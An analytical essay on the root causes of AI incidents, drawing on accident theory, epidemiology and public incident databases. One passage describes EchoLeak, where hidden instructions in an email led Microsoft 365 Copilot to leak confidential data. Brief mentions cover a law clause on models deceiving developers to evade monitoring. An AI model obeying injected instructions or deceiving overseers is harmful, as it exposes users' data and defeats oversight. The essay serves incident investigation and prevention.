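# Root causes of deployed AI incidents: fixable defects and interaction effects

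## What counts as an incident, a defect and an interaction effect

Root cause analysis means working back from a harmful event to find what must change to prevent it from happening again. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and chemical plants. Companies, regulators and researchers now do it for artificial intelligence (AI) systems in everyday use, such as chatbots, driver-assistance software and work-scheduling tools. Some investigators find a repairable flaw in one part. Others conclude that the harm arose from how people, software and the workplace interacted, and that no single part explains it. The difference affects who is responsible for the harm and what they should do about it.

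On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving users nonsense. A language model writes by repeatedly picking numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a change meant to improve the product introduced a bug that made the low-level routines for the model's arithmetic return wrong results on some configurations of graphics chips, so the numbers it picked were slightly off. Seven minutes after announcing that it was investigating, OpenAI announced that it had identified the problem, and ChatGPT was running normally within eight hours.

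Starbucks used an algorithm to allocate shifts in its stores according to how many customers it predicted. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes schedules that kept changing, often at short notice, and weekly hours that varied dramatically, so workers could neither count on their income nor plan their lives outside work. The tool had no bug and worked as intended, fitting staffing to demand and saving the company money, and Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship. Hoffmann classes the case as "integration harm", meaning harm from putting a working system into a setting that it does not suit, and keeps the term "AI failure" for errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output.

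### Incidents and near misses

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Because the definition includes "use", an incident can occur without a malfunction. The definition also covers harm from two or more AI systems acting on each other, including agents, which take actions over several steps towards a goal set by a user. The Starbucks case fits this definition more easily than the ChatGPT case, in which it is hard to identify anyone who was harmed.

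Perset and Aranda call an event that could have caused harm but did not an "AI hazard", and they include near misses in this category. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find that the definitions now in use fall into two groups. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports, and the similar AIAAIC Repository count "near harm" as well as harm. Most laws and policy documents require actual harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for "serious incidents", as do three of the four clauses of the definition in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models. The fourth clause covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed. New York has since adopted California's definition.

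Aviation and the OECD use "incident" in almost opposite ways. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, took aviation's records as a model. In aviation, an "incident" is a near miss, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. If the fire burns someone first, it is an "accident". The OECD uses "incident" for events that cause harm.

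Including near misses in a collection of incidents probably affects which causes turn up. In many near misses one part failed and another caught the failure, so a collection that includes them should hold more lone faults than one limited to completed harm. The wider definition is more useful for studying causes, since a near miss and a disaster can start from the same fault. An AI incident is therefore an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, or nearly does. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how to count incidents, so a failure that recurs, or that one model spreads across many deployments, could be one incident or hundreds. Any claim about the share of incidents that are defects depends on the counting rule as well as the definition.

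### Causes, contributing factors and parts

The model is the trained system that turns inputs into outputs. The platform is the product around it, including its instructions, memory, ranking, permissions, interface and monitoring. The developer builds the model and the deployer puts it to use. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. In one of Hoffmann's examples, OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, so the insurer is the deployer and its customers are the users. A model flaw is a defect in the trained model's behaviour. The February 2024 bug was in the software that runs the model, so it was not a model flaw, even though OpenAI's lay explanation described the model as choosing the wrong numbers.

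A root cause is a cause whose removal would have prevented the incident and would prevent its recurrence, at the depth where the investigator chose to stop. Investigators who stop at different depths can therefore name different root causes for the same incident. On 25 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT and other OpenAI services met errors during two periods of less than an hour each. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to an incompatible configuration update that had disrupted an internal service that handles logins, among other things. Another investigator might ask why no check had stopped the update, and find a root cause in the company's procedures.

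A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it. The usual test of whether a factor was a cause is to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if that factor had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a version of this test, in which a malfunction caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in its concrete form without the malfunction. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system whose misreading of a medical image leads a physician to make a wrong diagnosis.

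The physician passes the same test, because the patient would have been safe if the physician had looked again and disagreed. An investigator can use the test to show that a factor mattered, but not to pick one factor as the cause, since several can pass at once.

What a reporter picks then depends on the form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's categories for how an AI system relates to an incident. In one example, very close to the Commission's, a diagnosis tool suggests a wrong treatment and the physician accepts it. The paper classes this as "overreliance", an indirect link in which the user failed to exercise proper oversight. The Commission presents its version as harm that the AI system's error caused indirectly. The OECD framework lets reporters tick several boxes, which reduces the conflict, but a reporter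 who ticks only one has already decided much of the incident's diagnosis.

The Starbucks case doesn't fit Perset and colleagues' list well. "Direct cause" requires a malfunction or an erroneous output, and there was neither. The remaining options are "contributing factor", which they reserve for a supportive or secondary role; operator error through "inappropriate application"; and "other". The form also has an optional box for incidents linked to the interaction of multiple AI systems, but the Starbucks case involved one system and many employees.

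### Two questions in one contrast

The distinction between "fixable defects" and "interaction effects" combines two questions: whether the cause lies in one component or in a combination of them, and whether a single change would stop the harm from recurring. All four pairings of answers occur, so a single change is sometimes enough even when the cause lies in a combination, and sometimes not enough when it lies in one component.

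| | A single change would stop recurrence | No single change would stop recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in one component | A faulty routine garbles ChatGPT's text, and engineers correct the routine | A translation model turns "good morning" into "attack them", and no repair rules out the next such error |
| Cause in a combination | Starbucks' scheduler follows customer numbers while staff need steady hours; a rule on notice and minimum hours would probably be enough | Doctors hold back painkillers because of a risk score, a legal duty to consult it and the fear of prosecution |

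A fixable defect, in the top left, is a departure from intended behaviour in one identifiable component, where repairing that component alone would stop recurrence. The mistranslation beside it is a real case that ended in the arrest of the person who had posted the greeting on social media. McGregor wrote in 2020 that no technical measure could prevent such mistakes and that a company could only reduce the risk, for instance by clearly marking the text as a machine translation. Translation models have improved a great deal since then, but lowering the error rate does not stop such mistakes from recurring.

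The bottom-right example comes from Hoffmann's account of NarxCare, a tool that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should inform decisions, not automate them. But many states require prescribers to consult the program, and some let the police search the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences rely heavily on the score, and patients in chronic pain struggle to get medication they need. Repealing the duty to consult would not remove the fear of prosecution, and if the police lost access to the data, doctors would still have to look at a score they may later have to justify ignoring. A more accurate score would help some patients, but probably not those whose doctors have decided to avoid all risk.

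For the second question, a change counts as a repair only if the system still does the job someone wanted it for. This restriction is needed because withdrawing a system always stops the harm it does. After Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire, it sent officers out on about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number. An evaluation that Hoffmann cites found that officers became slower to reach people who had called 911. Switching the microphones off would presumably end the delay, but it would do little to explain what went wrong.

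People often describe the harms in the bottom row as "emergent". AI researchers also use that word for behaviour that nobody anticipated before release, which is roughly how Sidhu and colleagues use it. Here it has an older and narrower meaning, a property that a combination has but none of its parts has alone. Unsteady income was not a property of the Starbucks forecast, the optimiser or the staff. Most of the harm would go away if the same tool were used for people who like irregular shifts, or if the same staff had a manager with a fixed rota. An emergent harm can be quite predictable and, as the table shows, easy to repair.

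An interaction effect is harm that arises from a combination of users, platform and models, and that none of them would produce alone at the same rate. Because the definition depends on rate, interaction effects are a matter of degree and can occur alongside defects. For example, a chatbot may occasionally give dangerous advice to anyone, but give it far more often to distressed users after a long conversation. This chatbot has both a defect and an interaction effect, and measurement is needed to determine how much of the harm comes from each.

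### When model behaviour is a defect

In ordinary software, a defect is fairly easy to define because someone has written down what a routine should return, and a defective routine returns something else. Developers don't specify a language model's behaviour in this way. They choose data and a training procedure, and training produces behaviour that depends on billions of numbers nobody set by hand, so there is no line of code to check against a requirement. Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave, but these are in ordinary prose, and two careful readers can disagree about whether a particular reply complied.

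The European Commission's draft defines a malfunction as either a function that does not perform as intended or a failure to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The second test is easier to check, but it applies to average performance. If a provider documents that its scan reader misses 5 per cent of tumours, a missed tumour is within specification, and only a rise in the rate would be a malfunction. Yet the Commission also lists "misclassifications", without qualification, among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, next to significant drops in accuracy. Because the provider writes the documentation, one that states a low level of performance will have few defects under the second test.

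Whether a failure counts as a defect depends on the standard the system is held to, as two cases that Hoffmann classes as AI failures show. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set home-care hours for people with disabilities mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to wrong calculations for more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries. This was plainly a defect, because the software departed from the programme's rules. COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, is harder to classify. ProPublica found in 2016 that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Calling that a defect assumes that the tool should make this error equally often for both groups. I think most people would agree that it should, but a buyer who had asked only for overall accuracy could reply that the tool met its specification.

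People who agree that a model behaved wrongly may still disagree about whether the model was at fault. As an example of human error, Perset and colleagues describe a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data and gets incorrect predictions. They reason that the AI "may function as intended" and that the mistake happened in its development. An engineer looking at the same predictions would more likely report a model flaw.

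Model flaws are also harder to repair. Hoffmann explains why the usual practice of finding and patching security weaknesses works poorly for trained models. An effective patch may not exist or may cost too much, it may create other weaknesses or make the model perform worse, and a defence against one attack often fails against a similar one. Much of this should also apply to flaws unrelated to attacks, because further training to correct one behaviour can disturb others. A model flaw can therefore lie entirely within one component and still not be a fixable defect.

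### Who needs the classification

Engineers want a cause they can act on, so a record is useful to them if it describes a situation to test. McGregor gives the example of a Chinese camera system that shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a passing bus. Developers of image recognition for self-driving cars can add such pictures to their safety tests without settling who was to blame.

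Regulators want to know whether the same harm is likely elsewhere, and they need intact evidence to find out. An engineer's quickest repair may alter that evidence. The AI Act requires a provider to investigate a serious incident without delay, but also to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Courts have to decide whether a particular party owes something to a particular person, so a finding that everything contributed doesn't help them much, and companies know this. A company that attributes an incident to a bug it can fix is able to close the matter, but it also admits that the product was faulty. It admits much less if it attributes the incident to user error or complex circumstances.

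Injured people usually know the least about the system, although the answer matters most to them. In Arkansas, people complained for some time that their care hours had fallen even though their health had not changed. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

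## What accident theory says about single causes

Safety researchers were debating whether accidents have single causes long before anyone deployed AI. In the 1930s, Heinrich described an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, four of which mainly represented something about the person involved. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions in such a model shape how investigators proceed, and so what they find. Charles Perrow, James Reason and Nancy Leveson later shifted the search for causes away from the person, but they disagreed about where to look instead.

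### Accidents in complex systems

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, which damaged its core. According to Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, a faulty valve that let water into the wrong system probably started the accident. A relief valve then stuck open, but the control panel showed it as closed because the indicator registered only the command to close, not the valve's position. The operators could not directly measure the water level in the core. Pressure was low in the core but high in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates it. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because they feared the pressuriser would fill completely, which can damage the plant. By all accounts this was their most significant error, yet some of the manufacturer's experts shared their fear.

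Perrow, a sociologist, calls this a "normal accident", meaning that such accidents are bound to happen eventually, not that they are common. Most of the faults were ordinary and would have mattered little alone, but they combined in a way that nobody on site could follow. Perrow writes that "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand", and on this view it hardly matters which fault came first.

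*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two properties that Perrow held responsible for accidents. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, which operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other manufacturers' designs, so the operators had little time to discover that they had misread the situation.

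Perrow doubted that engineers could remove the danger, because the backups they add make a system more complex. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in a demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, forecasts incidents with the same mechanism when companies put AI agents in charge of repairing failing software. Hochstein thinks the agents will fix many faults but may make a hard case worse before any human joins in. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' attempted repairs.

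Reason (2000), a psychologist, contrasts a "person approach", in which people blame individuals for forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness, with a "system approach", in which they examine working conditions and build defences. Reason compares the defences to a stack of slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice is a barrier and its holes are weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random. A hazard causes harm only when all the holes line up.

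The Swiss cheese model gives more reason for hope than Perrow's theory, because closing a hole in one barrier or adding another barrier should lower the risk. How much it helps depends on whether the barriers fail independently. Two checks that each miss one dangerous output in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 if their misses are unrelated, but one in 100 if they miss the same ones. A company that uses one language model to check the answers of a similar model should probably expect a rate in between.

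Holes may also grow for a shared reason. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, follows the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen in arguing that major accidents often come from a gradual drift under cost pressure, not from a coincidence of independent failures. Before the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, managers had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. Leveson thinks something else would have set off the disaster if one worker had not left out a safety disk that day.

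Leveson also argues that an accident can happen without any part failing. The programmers of a chemical reactor in England had instructions that, if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the atmosphere, even though every component, including the software, had met its specification.

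Leveson attributes accidents to inadequate control over how parts behave together. Investigators who use her model, STAMP, look for the safety constraint that someone should have enforced, such as "cooling must keep up with the reaction". They then ask why the designers, managers and regulators did not enforce it. The Starbucks scheduler fits this account well because nobody had constrained it to keep workers' hours steady.

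### Inevitable accidents and neglected repairs

Andrew Hopkins disputes Perrow's theory even for its main example, Three Mile Island. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argues that management failures readily explain the accident, and that similar failures, particularly in passing on information, explain a wide variety of other disasters. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he also argues that the theory covers very few accidents, rests on ill-defined concepts and offers little guidance for policy.

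Perrow's own account contains much of the evidence for this. The relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants, and once before in the same unit at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 it stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at about 9 per cent of capacity, and the operators found the fault before it caused any damage. An engineer from the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated and wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn every plant with the same equipment. The memo moved between departments for months without an answer, and the company sent it out only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

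Perrow replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight. American utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and the people who gave the memo low priority had other safety work that seemed more urgent. The repair was also not straightforward. The new instructions proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them some months later, and a revision made them similar to the old ones again.

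Hopkins's account of the Three Mile Island accident is more convincing than Perrow's. An engineer had described the dangerous sequence in writing, so it was foreseeable, and some fixes did not depend on operators guessing correctly. An indicator could have shown the valve's real position. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox also made its reactors shut down whenever the turbine did, which reduced their dependence on the valve. Perrow is still right that nobody can list every dangerous combination in advance, but Dulac and colleagues reply that safety doesn't require such a list. A ship can carry lifeboats even if its designers haven't foreseen every way it might sink. They also think Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs or loosen the coupling, as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft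 far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes.

The dispute also affects who is held responsible for an accident. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's summary of Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Hopkins notes that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line staff, and that explaining the accident by management failures does this equally well. Investigators can therefore defend the operators without calling the accident inevitable.

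In Perrow's view, companies avoid the label "normal accident" because it would admit both liability and the prospect of further disasters, and prefer to claim a "unique" accident, such as an earthquake, for which nobody is liable. Failing that, they claim a "discrete" accident, in which a single part failed and a repair will prevent a recurrence. Babcock & Wilcox made the second claim, blaming one valve and the operators. Perrow did not mean to excuse owners, but a company can use his argument that way by blaming complexity and leaving out his conclusion that some systems are too dangerous to run. If an inquiry blames only "the system", nobody has to change anything. Investigators can avoid this by stating who could have changed each contributing condition and what they knew at the time.

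### Counting causes that act together

Most diseases have several causes, so epidemiologists have a more exact way to describe causes that act together. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) sets out a model that Rothman introduced in 1976. A "sufficient cause" is a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the outcome, and each member is a "component cause". For example, someone whose balance has been poor since a head injury may slip on an icy path years later and break a hip. The injury and the ice are components of the same sufficient cause, perhaps along with the shoes and the lack of a handrail. Removing any one of them would have prevented that fracture. But the same outcome can have several sufficient causes, so removing the ice will not prevent every broken hip.

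Suppose a chatbot's model has a flaw, one platform setting is risky, and the company knows how many incidents occur per 10,000 sessions for each combination of flaw and setting. The numbers are invented, but researchers can measure such rates in controlled experiments.

| Incidents per 10,000 sessions | Safe setting | Risky setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the flaw | 1 | 3 |
| Model with the flaw | 2 | 30 |

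With neither problem there is 1 incident. The flaw alone adds 1 and the setting alone adds 2, so if their effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 4. It is 30, and the other 26 incidents are the interaction:

30 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 26

We add the 1 back because the 2 and the 3 each include the incident that would have happened anyway, so subtracting both removes it twice.

Now suppose both problems are present and the company can repair one. Repairing the model lowers the rate from 30 to 3, preventing 27 incidents (90 per cent). Changing the setting lowers it from 30 to 2, preventing 28 (93 per cent). The two shares add up to 183 per cent because 26 of the incidents need both problems, so either repair prevents them and they count towards both shares.

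Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute over this point. In the 1970s, scientists at the American National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that these left far less than 40 per cent for work. Rothman and Greenland call this a fallacy, because one case of cancer can have several causes, so the sum of the shares has no upper limit.

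When causes are joint, the percentage of incidents due to defects depends on how "due to" is defined. In the example, 90 per cent of the incidents would not have happened without the model flaw, but only 1 in 30, about 3 per cent, needed the flaw and not the setting. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives either one as "the share due to defects" is unclear unless it includes the definition. A clearer report would put the joint incidents in a separate class. The shares would then be 3 per cent from the flaw alone, 7 per cent from the setting alone, 87 per cent from both and 3 per cent from neither, which add up to 100. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a method of this kind for diseases. If a form has space for only one cause, whoever fills it in has to assign the 26 joint incidents on other grounds.

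The shares also depend on how common each condition is. Suppose the model always has the flaw but only a tenth of sessions use the risky setting. The average rate is then 4.8, since nine tenths of sessions have a rate of 2 and one tenth have a rate of 30. Repairing the model is now better than changing the setting, even though the flaw and the setting are the same as before. The repair would lower the average to 1.2 and prevent 75 per cent of incidents, while changing the setting would lower it to 2 and prevent 58 per cent.

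Observers can therefore disagree in good faith about a cause when each sees a different factor vary. Rothman and Greenland describe a kind of fowl that develops yellow shanks only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who has only the susceptible strain, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, and concludes that the cause is diet. Similarly, a developer that supplies one flawed model to many companies will see incidents cluster on the platforms with the risky setting, and will tend to conclude that the setting is the cause. A deployer that uses this setting for several models will see incidents cluster on the flawed model, and will tend to conclude that the model is the cause.

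This arithmetic measures interaction by subtracting rates, whereas many studies compare ratios. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* explains that the two methods imply different models of a joint effect. In a hypothetical table from Rothman and Greenland, smoking alone multiplies a cancer rate by 4, drinking alone multiplies it by 3, and both together multiply it by 12. A researcher who compares ratios would report no interaction, since 4 times 3 is 12. A researcher who subtracts rates would attribute half of the cases among people who do both to smoking and drinking acting together. Subtraction is the better guide for choosing a repair because it counts the incidents that the repair would prevent.

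Even then, we can't infer the mechanism from the rates. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) shows that different patterns of individual susceptibility can produce identical rates. Some sessions might go wrong with either problem alone, and these offset the sessions that go wrong only when both are present, so 26 is a net figure.

The calculation also assumes that a repair removes one cause and changes nothing else. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) argues that a preventable share means little unless someone can name an intervention that removes only that cause. For instance, eliminating obesity through diet would affect deaths differently from eliminating it through liposuction. Retraining a model may remove one flaw and introduce another, so the prevention of 27 incidents is only a prediction until someone measures the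 rate after the repair.

### How investigators apply this to AI

Leveson argues that the point where an investigator stops tracing causes is arbitrary, and that people who want to assign blame often stop when they reach a suitable person. In 1995 an American Airlines jet turned towards mountains near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo and the flight computer selected another beacon, Romeo. Leveson lists seven explanations, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, the airline's training, a mismatch between the charts and the computer's database, and the lack of an international standard. Each fully explains how the request to fly towards Rozo led to the wrong entry.

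*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a case that shows how the choice of method affects where the search for causes stops. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

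To draw a fault tree, an investigator writes the harmful event at the top and works backwards, asking what would have been enough to produce it. Conditions that must all hold meet at an "and" gate, and alternatives meet at an "or" gate. For EchoLeak, the top event is that confidential data leaves the company. An "and" gate below it joins four conditions: a hostile email arrives, Copilot reads it, the model follows the hidden instructions, and no filter stops the output. The smallest combinations of conditions that produce the top event correspond to Rothman's sufficient causes. A complete tree therefore shows which conditions act together to cause the event and where one change would break the combination.

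Investigators who use fault trees tend to stop when they reach a component. Leveson complains that many trees contain a box labelled "Software Fails", which is useless because software usually does what its engineers intended. A box labelled "model follows hidden instructions" has much the same problem, because it names the behaviour to prevent, but the reasons for that behaviour lie in training and can't easily be divided into smaller failures. The English reactor accident would be hard to draw as a conventional fault tree, since none of the reactor's parts failed.

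The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), used in aviation, directs attention to people and organisations. An investigator starts with the unsafe act, such as an error of skill, and then looks for its preconditions, unsafe supervision and finally organisational influences. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI tool, the investigator would ask whether the doctor was tired or rushed, who set the workload, why the hospital bought the tool and how it trained staff to use it. This helps to prevent a premature verdict of human error, which is easy to reach because operators rarely follow written procedures exactly and an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule. Leveson thinks this helps to explain why operator error is the official cause of 70 to 80 per cent of accidents.

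Investigators using HFACS usually don't look for causes outside the organisation. In the Cali case, the scheme has an obvious place for the airline's training, but not for the chart supplier or the missing international standard. EchoLeak is hard to fit into the part of the scheme that covers the operator's actions, because the user did nothing. An investigator would have to treat the model as the operator, or start with the engineers who let Copilot read strangers' emails and confidential files together.

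Ezell and colleagues adapt the human-factors approach to agents, partly because draft European rules called for root cause analyses without describing how to do them. They sort causes into three kinds and identify the records an investigator needs for each. They use "scaffolding" to mean the code that connects a model to its user and tools, and "system prompt" to mean the developer's standing instructions to the model.

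| Kind of factor | What it includes | Records specific to it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documents, change logs, code |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the available information | User prompts, outside material such as web pages, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
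| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | None |

To investigate cognitive errors, investigators use the model's written reasoning, its outputs and actions, and details such as timestamps. These records also bear on the other two kinds of factor. To rerun the incident, investigators also need the exact model version, its settings and access to the system. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for observable faults in behaviour and do not assume that an agent has a humanlike mind. In one of their examples, a coding agent adding payments to a website could overlook part of the existing code (observation), fail to realise that subscriptions need repeat billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one exists (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action).

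An investigator starts with the cognitive error, since it is closest to the harm, and then looks for the system and contextual factors that led to it. In EchoLeak, Copilot may have failed to distinguish instructions hidden in an email from the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The contextual factor was the hostile email in the inbox. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to catch the incoming instructions or stop the confidential data from leaving. Public advisories don't contain enough detail to settle which error occurred. The repair depends on the answer, because training a model to recognise hidden instructions would do little if it already recognises them. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning, though the reasoning is imperfect evidence because what a model writes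 does not always match how it reached its answer. They would also need the change logs to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

Some factors fit more than one category. An investigator could call an agent's badly specified goal a system factor, because it is part of the training, or a contextual one, because it describes the task. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category best helps to identify a repair. This is sensible for engineers, but it means that a count of "system" and "contextual" causes does not measure where the fault lay.

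The framework also leaves out most of the upper half of HFACS. It covers the developer's design choices but has no category for the deadline, budget or management decision behind them, so an investigator who follows it closely will tend to stop at the technical system. Many investigators will have to stop sooner because the records are gone. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

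## What public incident databases record as the cause

Fault trees and calculations of joint causes need detailed records, which outsiders rarely have. Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from two databases built largely from press reports: the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. On 17 June 2026, the first held 1,505 records and the second 2,249, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Several research groups have sorted such records by cause, with very different results. They looked at different incidents and gave their coders different lists of causes to choose from.

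### How editors gather the records

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Editors check the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), several of whom work on the database, describe this process in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports from about 1,200 websites. Most of the material was already public, such as news articles, legal claims and company disclosures. An incident requires only an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated", so editors don't have to establish that the system caused the harm, or even that the harm occurred.

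AIAAIC's editors also accept submissions and review them by hand. Their definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public". A harm that builds up slowly or stays inside a company is unlikely to meet it.

Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with the word "agent" in their titles, and found only six in both. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same method would put the total here at about 53 incidents (20 × 16 / 6), of which the two databases together hold 30. This estimate is rough, because drawing on the same press lowers it, while any differences in how the databases' editors title the same event raise it.

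A third collection, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, uses software for the work that editors do in the other two. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards news events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents or hazards. If articles about the same event lead to different classifications, the monitor uses the most common one. Researchers who study causes have tended to prefer the edited collections.

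None of these collections has one official list of causes. The AI Incident Database hosts several coding schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of these schemes to the whole database, so a percentage based on one scheme describes only the incidents that someone chose to code.

### Schemes that list technical causes

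Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), one of the hosted schemes, consists of three linked lists: what the system was for, how its makers built it, and which technical failures led to the harm. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents it as early work.

News reports usually reveal the system's goal but not its methods or the failures that caused the incident, so annotators have to infer those. If a report describes a harmful mistranslation, for example, the annotator records "translation" as the goal and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator uses the methods in those systems and expert knowledge of translation models to infer how this one probably worked, then infers the likely failures in the same way. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and can attach the supporting passage and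 their reasons.

Pittaras and McGregor reported results for 41 incidents, about 12 per cent of the database at the time. The incidents had an average of 3.78 technical causes each, and 51 per cent of all annotations were only "potential". The causes themselves were probably less certain than this suggests. An average incident had 7.41 labels, of which 1.20 were goals, and goals are nearly always known. If every goal was known, the uncertain labels all fell among the methods and causes, and made up about 61 per cent of them:

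(0.5132 × 7.41) / (7.41 − 1.20) ≈ 0.61

Annotators also consult earlier labels, which helps when a report has few details but could spread an early mistake to similar incidents. Later reviewers can at least use the written reasons to find the mistake.

The larger problem for our question is that GMF has no way to record an interaction between a system and the people around it. An annotator can record a combination of faults inside the software by listing several technical causes for one incident. But the Starbucks scheduler had no technical fault, so the annotator would have to leave the cause blank or use a label that doesn't quite fit. Paeth and colleagues recognise that the database includes incidents in which the technology worked as intended, such as those involving deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video), and they suggest not applying GMF to them. This is sensible for engineers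 looking for faults to avoid, but it means that every incident with a GMF cause has a technical cause, so nobody can use the scheme to estimate what share of incidents are defects.

In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels, about a quarter of the database. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page now gives counts for individual labels but no total. If annotators have not labeled any more incidents since then, about one in eight of the 1,505 incidents in the June 2026 copy have GMF labels.

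The most common "known" failure on that page is "generalization failure" (68 incidents), in which a model did badly on inputs unlike those it learned from. The next most common are unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and misinformation generation hazard (36). Several of these labels mainly describe what an outsider could see going wrong. An engineer can learn from "generalization failure" that the model handled a new situation badly, but not why. Leveson has a similar complaint about the "Software Fails" box in fault trees. Labels that point to something inside the development process, such as "limited dataset" (26) and "underfitting" (15), are among the most common "potential" failures, so annotators seem to be most certain about causes that are close to the symptom.

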